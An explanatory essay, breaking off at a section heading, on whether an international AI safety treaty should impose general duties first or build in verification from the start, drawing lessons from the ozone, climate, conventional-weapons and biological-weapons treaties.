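# General duties and verification in an international AI treaty

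## The question and the terms it uses

An international AI safety treaty would be a binding agreement in which governments promise to prevent certain kinds of dangerous AI development, both in their own laboratories and in companies on their territory. As of late 2026, no global treaty of this kind provides for checks on the computing power that developers use, but governments and researchers are discussing one, and Singapore made a proposal in 2026. Negotiators would have to decide early whether to write a treaty that obliges states to prevent dangerous AI development without saying how anyone would check, or to bind no one until they had settled the inspection rules. States can agree more quickly on a treaty without inspection rules, but they can also break it without anyone noticing. Waiting for the rules may mean having no treaty for years, while AI changes quickly.

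Diplomats faced the same choice when negotiating over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the ozone layer, and they made different choices. The results depended a good deal on how treaties are made, and most of all on how many times a government has to win approval at home.

### How states make a treaty

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a written agreement between states under international law counts as a treaty whether it is called a treaty, convention or protocol, and whether it consists of one document or several related ones.

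States begin by negotiating a text. An international conference adopts the text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The states then authenticate the text as final, after which none of them can change the wording alone. Next they sign, but signing a treaty with many parties usually creates no duty to carry out its terms. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that has signed but not ratified is only obliged to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

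Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. The interval between signing and ratifying gives the government time to obtain approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so a state can take credit for signing a treaty and then leave it unratified for decades.

A treaty binds the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force, so ratification does not always bind a state immediately. The text normally requires a certain number of ratifications, sometimes followed by a waiting period, and sometimes requires ratification by particular states. If it names those states individually, any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

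Changing a treaty takes the same formalities as making it. Many treaties set their own amendment procedure, and if a treaty does not, every party has to consent to a change. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a 2024 book chapter on a possible AI convention, Villalobos and Maas note that states have had difficulty amending treaties with many parties, and warn that a single detailed AI treaty could lock in its rules for decades.

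Adding a protocol avoids amending the treaty but brings back the problem of approval. A protocol that contains new duties is legally a separate treaty, so a state that has ratified the parent treaty must normally ratify the protocol too. This is a serious obstacle in the United States. The president submits a treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee may report it to the full chamber or decline to act. If the committee does not act, the treaty stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The final vote is on a resolution of ratification, which empowers the president to ratify and needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, that means 67, so 34 senators can stop a treaty. Senators can also attach conditions. Even after Senate approval, the president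 may decide not to ratify, as Arthur Rynearson pointed out in an interview on the U.S. Senate's website.

Suppose the Senate consents to a general AI treaty and a verification protocol follows eight years later. The protocol also needs a two-thirds vote, and every Senate seat will have been up for election since the first vote. Senators who vote against the protocol can truthfully say they still support the general treaty.

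A president could avoid the second vote by using an executive agreement. Presidents submit treaties to the Senate but not executive agreements, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. But using one for intrusive inspections of American companies would risk a fight. It is safer to draw up the protocol together with the treaty. According to the United Nations guide, ratifying a treaty normally also covers a protocol that the same states write to interpret it or to settle technical matters.

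### Framework conventions, protocols and annexes

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties, creates institutions, and leaves the details to later agreements. Villalobos and Maas describe a two-step process in which states first accept loosely defined obligations and then specify them in protocols, most of which are open only to states that have joined the parent convention. A typical framework convention states its objectives, lists broad commitments, and creates bodies to keep the process going, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat for administrative work.

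The broad commitments are general obligations, duties that a treaty places on its parties without specifying how to check compliance. They tend to require a state to take "measures" or "steps", or to develop policies, toward the treaty's aims. These clauses bind states from the treaty's entry into force, even if no protocol follows. A breach is hard to prove because a state that has taken some measures can claim to have complied, and its accusers can find little in the text to show otherwise.

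A protocol is a further agreement attached to a treaty. States may conclude it later and ratify it separately, or sign it together with the treaty. An annex is part of the treaty itself and contains technical details, such as lists of equipment, reporting forms or inspection timetables. A state that ratifies the treaty normally accepts its annexes too, and the parties can often change an annex through an easier procedure than the main text requires. This easier procedure could matter a good deal for AI, since any figure for computing power that negotiators choose will soon be out of date.

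Many treaties mix these forms. Villalobos and Maas mention the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, whose drafters wrote detailed obligations on transporting waste but left liability to a later protocol. States can settle what they agree on and postpone the rest. With AI, the dispute is over whether they can safely postpone verification.

### The parts of a verification system

Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether parties keep their obligations. A panel of government experts, reporting to the United Nations (2007), wanted verification to detect violations early enough for the other parties to respond, and to deter states from attempting them. Verification also lets states that comply show that they do.

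The process starts with declarations, in which each state formally reports its own facilities, stocks or activities. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, distinguishes the baseline declaration a state makes at the outset from the periodic reports that follow. The staff of a treaty body can then compare the declarations with other information.

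Monitoring supplies much of that information. The term is narrower than verification and covers only the means of obtaining data, such as cameras in a plant, seismometers that detect nuclear tests, or inspectors stationed permanently beside a missile factory. States also watch each other with their own satellites and other remote sensors, which are called national technical means.

An inspection is a visit to a site for a limited time. Routine inspections follow a schedule that the inspected state knows in advance. In a challenge inspection, one party suspects a violation and demands a visit at short notice. Under a "red light" rule, the visit goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it, while a "green light" rule requires that body to vote in favour first. To protect any secrets that do not concern the treaty, the rules often allow the host to cover equipment or switch off certain computers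 while inspectors are present.

An international inspectorate can report what it found, but the United Nations panel held that the states party to the treaty are ultimately responsible for judging compliance, so politics enters into the judgment. The panel also thought that verification deters violations only if clear and assured consequences follow. After an honest mistake, these may be advice and technical help. A deliberate violation that threatens other states may go to the UN Security Council. UNIDIR and VERTIC concede that even a good verification system can do little to deter a government that does not care whether it is caught.

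No verification system catches every violation, but they consider one adequate if it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act. They add that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because finding the banned object is enough to prove a violation. An AI treaty that permits small training runs and restricts large ones is a limit, so it would probably be harder to verify than a ban. Inspectors would have to measure training runs as well as find them.

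### Compute and model oversight

An AI treaty would have two main things to check, compute and the models themselves. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). To train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a developer runs a very large number of specialised chips together for weeks or months, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. This gives inspectors something physical to look for. A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute above which certain duties apply. But compute does not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a more efficient training method can bring a dangerous model under the threshold, so a treaty that checked only compute could miss it. Model oversight means testing, auditing and supervising AI models and their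 developers. It examines the models more directly, but it gives outsiders much more access to a company's secrets than counting chips does. A treaty that used only model oversight would also rely on developers to disclose which models they had.

### Four designs

Negotiators normally work out verification along with the rest of a treaty. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that they sometimes run short of time and leave the details for later, which may make agreement easier but may also jeopardise the treaty's implementation. The United Nations panel preferred treaties with properly worked-out verification procedures, wherever such procedures can expose a violation before it threatens the treaty's core security aims. The panel accepted that states might proceed by other means if they conclude that they cannot verify with confidence. This advice is compatible with all four designs that states have tried.

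1. Duties now, protocols perhaps later. States accept the obligations at once and may add verification if they ever agree on it. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention both started without an inspection system.
2. Duties now, verification by a deadline. The treaty binds each state to conclude a separate verification agreement within a fixed time. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does this to states without nuclear weapons. Villalobos and Maas suggest something close to it for AI, a list of protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps within set periods. A duty to negotiate is weaker than a duty to conclude, however.
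3. Signature now, ratification after verification. Governments sign but hold back ratification until they have a verification protocol that satisfies them. A US–Soviet treaty of 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on a new protocol.
4. Verification inside the treaty from the first day. States ratify the duties and the inspection rules together, as with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Villalobos and Maas would like an institution to be able to verify compliance with an AI convention immediately. If a detailed system proves politically impossible, they would settle for a basic one that the conference of the parties can develop without necessarily needing a protocol.

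### One duty, written four ways

Take a simple duty: no undeclared training run above a threshold. The wordings in the table are invented, as are the time limits.

| Design | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Duties now, protocols perhaps later | Each party shall take appropriate measures to prevent undeclared training runs of a dangerous size. The parties may adopt protocols on thresholds, declarations and inspections. |
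| Duties now, verification by a deadline | No party shall carry out or permit an undeclared training run above the threshold in Annex A. Each party shall conclude a verification agreement with the Agency within 18 months of entry into force. |
| Signature now, ratification after verification | No party shall carry out or permit an undeclared training run above the threshold in Annex A. The signatories shall negotiate a verification protocol and shall ratify it together with this treaty. |
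| Verification inside the treaty | No party shall carry out or permit an undeclared training run above the threshold in Annex A. Each party shall declare its large computing sites within 60 days, and each planned run above the threshold 30 days before it starts. Inspectors may visit declared sites, and any other site at a party's request, under the procedures in Annex B. |

Suppose that states signed the treaty a year ago and those free to ratify it did so promptly. Satellite images show a large new data centre in one of them, and a rival government suspects that developers there are training a model in secret.

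If the treaty leaves verification to protocols that might be adopted later, the rival can do little more than complain at the next conference of the parties. The treaty sets no threshold and provides no inspectors. The accused government can answer, perhaps correctly, that it has taken appropriate measures.

A deadline for concluding verification agreements changes this somewhat. The annex sets a numerical limit, so a secret run above it would plainly break the treaty, but the accused state still has several months to conclude its agreement and need not admit inspectors before then. After the eighteen months, a state without an agreement is in breach, and anyone can see this without an inspection. The deadline does not guarantee a good agreement, because each state can bargain with the agency over inspectors' rights unless the treaty also sets a minimum.

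If states are waiting for a protocol before they ratify the treaty, its ban does not bind them yet. The signatories owe each other only the good-faith duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and lawyers could disagree about whether a single training run would do that. But the rival has not given up any of its own training runs in exchange for a promise it cannot check.

If the treaty itself contains the verification rules, the rival can look for the data centre in the other state's declarations and then demand an inspection. Failing to declare a site large enough to fall under the reporting rule is already a violation, regardless of how its chips were used. But this treaty is also the least likely to be ratified promptly, because negotiators would have to agree on every threshold, form and right of access before anyone signed, and the US Senate would have to accept the whole package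 in one vote. A year after signature, the treaty might well have too few ratifications to be in force.

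## Ozone, climate and conventional weapons: framework first, protocols later

Governments have several times accepted general duties first and left limits and checks to later protocols. They did so for the ozone layer in 1985 and the climate in 1992, and a 1980 convention on conventional weapons works similarly. The ozone convention led to a protocol that ended nearly all production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The climate convention led to a protocol that the United States never ratified, then to an agreement under which countries choose their own targets. The weapons convention has several protocols, but none provides for inspections, and its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding rule.

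### The Vienna Convention

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because the chemicals are stable and do not burn. The same stability lets them reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. By the early 1980s many scientists expected damage, but nobody had yet shown a large loss of ozone, and governments disagreed about restricting CFCs. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) postponed the decision on whether to restrict them.

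Article 2 obliges the parties to take "appropriate measures" against human activities likely to harm people or the environment by modifying the ozone layer. But each state acts according to its means and capabilities, and it has to control an activity only "should it be found" that the activity does harm. The article does not say who makes that finding. The treaty sets no limit on any chemical. An annex lists substances that might affect ozone, including CFCs but also methane, hydrogen and water.

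The convention has little on verification either. Parties report the measures they have taken, in a form and at intervals that they agree on later. They also exchange data on production and trade, as far as their trade-secret laws allow. If two parties disagree about compliance, a court or arbitrator can settle the matter only if both have accepted this in advance. Otherwise a conciliation commission makes a recommendation, which they must consider in good faith.

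The convention did give states a procedure for adding protocols. Their regular conference could adopt one at any meeting if the secretariat had circulated the text six months earlier, and eleven ratifications would normally bring it into force. The parties also promised to cooperate in measuring the atmosphere, including the gases that carry chlorine into it. Such measurements, which scientists had begun before the treaty, later revealed the most serious known violation of the ozone rules.

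### Limits, trade bans and adjustments

In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Negotiators agreed on the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987, before the convention had entered into force.

The protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used mainly to fight fires. It required most parties to hold their consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production. The protocol imposed only a freeze on halons, which started later. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay these limits by ten years.

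A government calculates its total by multiplying the weight of each chemical by a number for its effect on ozone, then adding the results. CFC-11 has a value of 1.0 and CFC-115 a value of 0.6, so 100 tonnes of CFC-115 count as 60. The government can replace one CFC with another as long as the total stays under the limit. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate it from factory and customs records without measuring how much gas escapes from millions of refrigerators.

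Each party had to send the secretariat its 1986 figures within three months of joining, and it has to report production, imports and exports every year. The 1987 text gives nobody a right to audit these reports, so a government could hide production by leaving it out.

States that stayed outside faced trade restrictions. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and they were to extend the ban later to products such as refrigerators. From 1993, a party's exports to non-parties counted as part of its own consumption. These rules made it less attractive to stay out and sell CFCs to everyone else. A non-party could escape the import bans if the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and it had submitted the data to prove it, which gave even countries that refused to join a reason to report.

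The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after at least eleven states had ratified it, and those states had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. This meant that early ratifiers would not have to restrict their own industries while the largest users did nothing. Enough states ratified for the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

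Its drafters expected the science to change, so they made some limits easy to tighten. The table compares the ways of changing the rules.

| Type of change | What it covers | Vote, if consensus fails | Which parties it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Deeper or faster cuts in chemicals already under control | Two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least half of the parties' total consumption | All, normally six months after formal notice |
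| New technical annex | Scientific, technical and administrative matters, such as a list of products | Two-thirds of the parties voting | All except those that object within six months |
| Amendment | New chemicals and other new duties | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Only those that ratify it |

The parties soon used adjustments to tighten the limits repeatedly, each time within eight to ten months and without asking their parliaments to ratify again. They agreed on one in London on 29 June 1990, and it entered into force on 7 March 1991 (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Further adjustments from November 1992 took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The parties adopted another set on 7 December 1995, which was to bind all of them from 5 August 1996, according to the United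 Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Together the adjustments of 1990 and 1992 turned a 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out.

A government that disliked an adjustment could not opt out of it, though it could leave the protocol after four years as a party, with a year's notice. The US Senate accepted this arrangement when it approved the protocol. An amendment, unlike an adjustment, needs new approval. In 2016 the parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many uses but warm the climate, and the Senate consented only in 2022. An AI treaty could use the same adjustment procedure for a compute threshold. The countries with the most computing power would probably demand a voting rule like the one that protected the largest users of CFCs.

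### How the parties deal with violations

Governments agreed on the limits before they agreed on what to do about a state that exceeded them. Article 8 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol only required the parties to approve a procedure for such cases at their first meeting. They adopted an interim version at their second meeting (UNEP, 1991) and the final one at their fourth, in 1992, through UNEP's *Decision IV/5*.

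UNEP's *Annex IV* sets out the procedure for handling suspected violations. A party that suspects another of breaking the rules sends its evidence to the secretariat, which asks the accused government for a reply. The secretariat can also raise problems it notices in the reports, and a state can report its own failure to comply. The case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations to all the parties. The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. According to UNEP's *Annex V*, the parties can respond with technical and financial help, a caution, or the suspension of rights under the protocol, including trade rights.

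This procedure suits a government that wants to comply and is struggling to, but it works poorly for investigating one that denies any violation.

### The CFC-11 emissions

The parties had agreed to phase out CFC production for nearly all uses by 2010. They had no inspectors, but scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were sampling the air at remote stations around the world. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used those samples to show that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

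Once production stops, CFC-11 escapes only from old foam and equipment, so its concentration in the air should fall faster as these stocks run down. It fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only about 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown.

Slower destruction of CFC-11 in the stratosphere could have caused some of this, so Montzka's team looked for signs of new emissions. Most of the gas comes from the Northern Hemisphere and takes time to mix into the southern one. The difference in concentration between the two had grown by 50%, and in the team's simulations it grew only when emissions rose.

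Samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested a source of CFC-11 in eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn air rich in CFC-11 also tended to contain other industrial chemicals that the region emits in large amounts, and wind calculations traced the air back there. The team found no link as strong in earlier years.

In a simple model of the atmosphere, CFC-11 emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to about 67,000 in 2014–2016. More detailed models suggested that the true increase might be only half as large. Montzka and colleagues considered innocent explanations. Demolition crews might have released more gas from old buildings, but this should have happened first in rich countries, and US emissions had fallen. Factories can make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably not in such amounts. The team concluded that the increase came from new,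 unreported production.

To find the source, scientists needed stations closer to it. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using data from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Eastern China accounted for around 60% of the global rise, according to a summary of the study in *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. Scientists have not located all of the rest. In The Conversation (2019), members of the research team acknowledged shortcomings in the networks that detect regional emissions.

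The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had meanwhile reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly 10,000 below their 2014–2017 average. The world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

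Verification succeeded here, but not through the treaty's own procedures. Public research programmes found the violation, and the Chinese government then acted against companies on its own territory. If the government had been responsible, it could have refused to invite the Implementation Committee. Emissions rose after 2012, but scientists did not publish the discovery until 2018 or the location until 2019. A six-year delay would give an AI developer time to train a dangerous model many times over.

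Air samples also cannot show whether a particular emission was legal. The protocol lets companies make some controlled chemicals as raw material for other products, and part of that material leaks. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline* describes signs of growing unreported CFC production, either as raw material or as a by-product. Measurements in *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* show that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another controlled chemical, in that period. An inspector inside the factories could tell a permitted leak from a violation much more easily.

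### The climate convention, Kyoto and Paris

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 followed the Vienna pattern. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) explains that the convention requires the United States to inventory its emissions each year but not to cut them. The US Senate approved it unanimously, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Singapore has since drawn on the convention, together with the law of the sea, as a model for AI.

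The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the binding limits. It required industrialised countries to bring their combined emissions about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any such agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

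Like the ozone protocol, the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force without large emitters. It needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the others could reach the emissions threshold only with Russia, which ratified in late 2004. The protocol entered into force in February 2005.

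Kyoto had stronger checks than the convention. Expert teams reviewed national inventories and could visit the country. A compliance committee could bar a state from selling emission allowances, and a state that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, with a 30% penalty. None of this applied to the United States. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and avoided the penalty. The protocol had no trade measures against countries that stayed out or left.

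With the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped negotiating each other's emissions limits. Each party must instead submit its own target, and a new one every five years. It must pursue measures towards the target but is not obliged to reach it.

The binding duties in the Paris Agreement are mostly about information. Every two years a party reports its emissions and progress, with some flexibility for developing countries. Technical experts review the report for errors and gaps, and other governments can question the country about it. The experts may not judge whether the target is ambitious enough. Article 13 requires the system to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". A separate committee can take up a government's failure to submit a required report, but it cannot impose a penalty. Paris shows that states can agree on fairly detailed reporting without agreeing on binding limits.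 The reports make it easier to see that a country is missing its target, but the treaty sets no penalty for missing it.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, as Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reported. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already withheld the country's emissions data from the UN for the first time. President Trump had also ordered a withdrawal from the framework convention on 7 January. EconoTimes's *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) dated that exit to 2027, so the United States is still a party.

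Leaving the convention may have longer-lasting effects than leaving the Paris Agreement. AP noted that President Obama joined Paris and President Biden rejoined it without a new Senate vote, relying on the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention. A later president might not be able to rely on that approval and could again need a two-thirds Senate vote. Freedman and colleagues call it a legal grey area whether a president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty the Senate has approved.

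The UN's 2026 emissions report projects that the world will warm by about 2.6 degrees Celsius this century if the remaining countries keep their pledges, 0.3 degrees more than a comparable estimate a year earlier (Harlan, 2026, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*). The report lists the abandoned US pledge as one reason for the worse outlook.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

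States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains general and procedural rules, and its protocols contain the restrictions. The three original protocols covered mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays.

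Article 4 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires a state to accept at least two protocols when it joins. This stops a government from joining without accepting any restrictions, as it can with the Vienna Convention. But each government chooses its own protocols and can begin with those that constrain it least. The United States joined in 1995 with the protocols on undetectable fragments and mines. It accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, with a reservation.

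The parties make decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. They still agreed on one against blinding lasers in 1995. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not expressly forbid developing or keeping them, and it exempts lasers that blind someone by accident, such as range-finders. It has no reporting or inspection rules. No army depended on blinding lasers or used them regularly at the time, so the protocol is an encouraging precedent for banning a technology early, but only where the armed forces do not expect to need it.

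In 2008, states that wanted to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, signed a separate convention prohibiting them. The United States and other countries with large stocks stayed outside it and supported a weaker protocol under the 1980 convention that would have banned mainly munitions made before 1980. About 50 states objected that this protocol would give new legitimacy to weapons many of them had just banned, and the talks collapsed in November 2011. The consensus rule, which protected reluctant military powers in many negotiations, also allowed their opponents to block this protocol.

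None of the protocols gives a party or an international body the right to inspect another state's weapons. Parties to the later rules on mines submit annual reports and can consult each other about suspected violations. A ban on using a weapon can be checked to some extent, because journalists, aid workers and investigators may find evidence after an attack, but they are much less likely to discover a secret stockpile.

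Autonomous weapons make this harder. Once activated, such a weapon can select and attack a target without further human approval. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (A News, 2026) points out that public information does not always show how involved humans were in a particular attack. Two drones may look identical even though only one has software that lets it fire without an operator. An inspector would have to examine the software, which the owner could change after the visit.

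At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements for a set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. The conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

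Diplomats told InfoCom that Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions (*ΟΗΕ*, 2026). Disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. Some observers now think supporters should prepare for talks outside the convention. In the UN General Assembly in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. A separate treaty could go ahead without the main military powers, as the cluster-munitions ban did, but it would not bind them.

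### Why the ozone protocol did better

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and governments could regulate them at the factory. DuPont, the largest, announced in 1988 that it would stop production. It could expect to sell substitutes, and international limits would force its competitors to change too. Governments did not have to ask the public to give up refrigerators. Limiting greenhouse gases, however, meant regulating the energy supply of almost every economy, and the alternatives to fossil fuels were expensive when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol.

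CFCs are also unusually easy to measure from outside a country. They have no significant natural source, so an unexpected amount in the air must have come from human activity. Carbon dioxide has large natural sources, as the Vienna Convention's annex notes, so it is much harder for scientists to check one country's reported emissions by measuring the air. Witnesses may see a weapon being used, but a stockpile gives off nothing that a distant station could detect.

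The ozone protocol used trade measures to make staying out less profitable, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries to change their industries. Kyoto gave its members few ways to put pressure on the United States. The weapons convention does not penalise non-members, and its members can refuse any protocol beyond the two they must accept.

Three treaties are too few to separate these causes. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica alarmed governments at the right time, and the United States supported the ozone limits but opposed Kyoto's terms a decade later. The blinding-laser protocol shows that states can agree without substitutes or trade measures when a ban requires them to give up little. The Vienna Convention also probably contributed little to the ozone protocol's success, since it had not entered into force when negotiators finished the protocol. It did give them an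 agreed procedure and a forum, but the cuts, trade rules and adjustments were new in 1987.

AI has some of the same advantages. A few companies make most of the advanced chips, so governments that agreed on a treaty could restrict sales to countries outside it. But developers have no harmless substitute for a more capable model, and atmospheric monitoring cannot detect a secret training run.

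## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without verification

Like a secret AI training run, a secret biological weapons programme gives off little that a distant sensor could detect. Governments nevertheless banned biological weapons in 1972, without inspectors, compulsory declarations or an organisation to run the treaty. The Soviet Union ratified the ban and broke it on a huge scale. After the Cold War, the parties spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. In 2026, they are still working out how to hold talks on another.

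### What the convention forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans making and keeping them. States began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the web page *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Under Article I, a party must never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The article does not list forbidden germs, so a vaccine company may grow anthrax bacteria to test its product, but a government would struggle to give a peaceful reason for growing tonnes of them.

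Specialists call this wording the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) points out that it covers even undiscovered pathogens. The parties have therefore never had to amend Article I to keep up with genetic engineering.

The same wording makes a violation harder to prove than it is under most complete bans, because an inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory freezer must still establish its purpose. An AI treaty that banned training models "for hostile purposes", with no compute threshold, would have the same problem.

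The parties had nine months to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful use, and none had to declare what it held or let anyone watch the destruction. If one party suspects another of a violation, Article V requires them to consult, directly or through the United Nations. Article VI lets a party complain to the Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council begins. But each of the Council's five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto an investigation.

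Governments have rarely used either procedure. Cuba asked for a consultative meeting in 1997 after accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, but the parties could not establish whether it had happened. Russia called another meeting in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. It then made the first Article VI complaint to the Security Council, where its proposal for an investigation failed with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

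### Why the drafters accepted it

Until the late 1960s, governments discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. British officials conceded that nobody could verify it in the usual sense, but they thought an imperfect ban was better than none.

Armies had little use for biological weapons because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, partly because the United States could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Joining the convention meant giving up nothing more, so the risk of Soviet cheating seemed tolerable.

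The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on its territory. In 1971 it agreed to a separate treaty on biological weapons, and that August it and the United States submitted identical drafts. An earlier British draft would have had the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but the superpowers left this out. The realistic choice was between an unverified ban and no ban. Negotiators left chemical weapons, which armies valued more, for a later treaty.

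The US Senate approved the convention unanimously in December 1974, despite its lack of inspections. Senators had held it up for two years, mainly because of a dispute over whether the 1925 protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it was already expanding its weapons programme. Its government had set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, an organisation that made vaccines and other civilian products while secretly developing weapons. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce anthrax by the tonne, prepared smallpox virus for use in weapons, and worked on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria.

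In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the matter in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva. The Soviet government repeated its explanation, and nobody had the right to inspect the site.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first found the story about the meat plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city, where they interviewed the families of the dead and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and livestock had died farther along the same line. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the release.

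Western governments learned the extent of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments pressed Moscow in private rather than complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In January 1991 a joint team visited four Soviet institutes and saw equipment that a civilian programme would hardly need, though their hosts denied any violation.

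In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited an illegal programme and ordered an end to it. He also said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on reciprocal visits, and experts went to some civilian sites over the next two years. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement broke down. Russian officials have since disputed the admission, and the United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme.

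The lack of inspections also left the Soviet side misinformed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had ended its programme two decades earlier, but the convention gave it no way to prove this.

### From expert group to draft protocol

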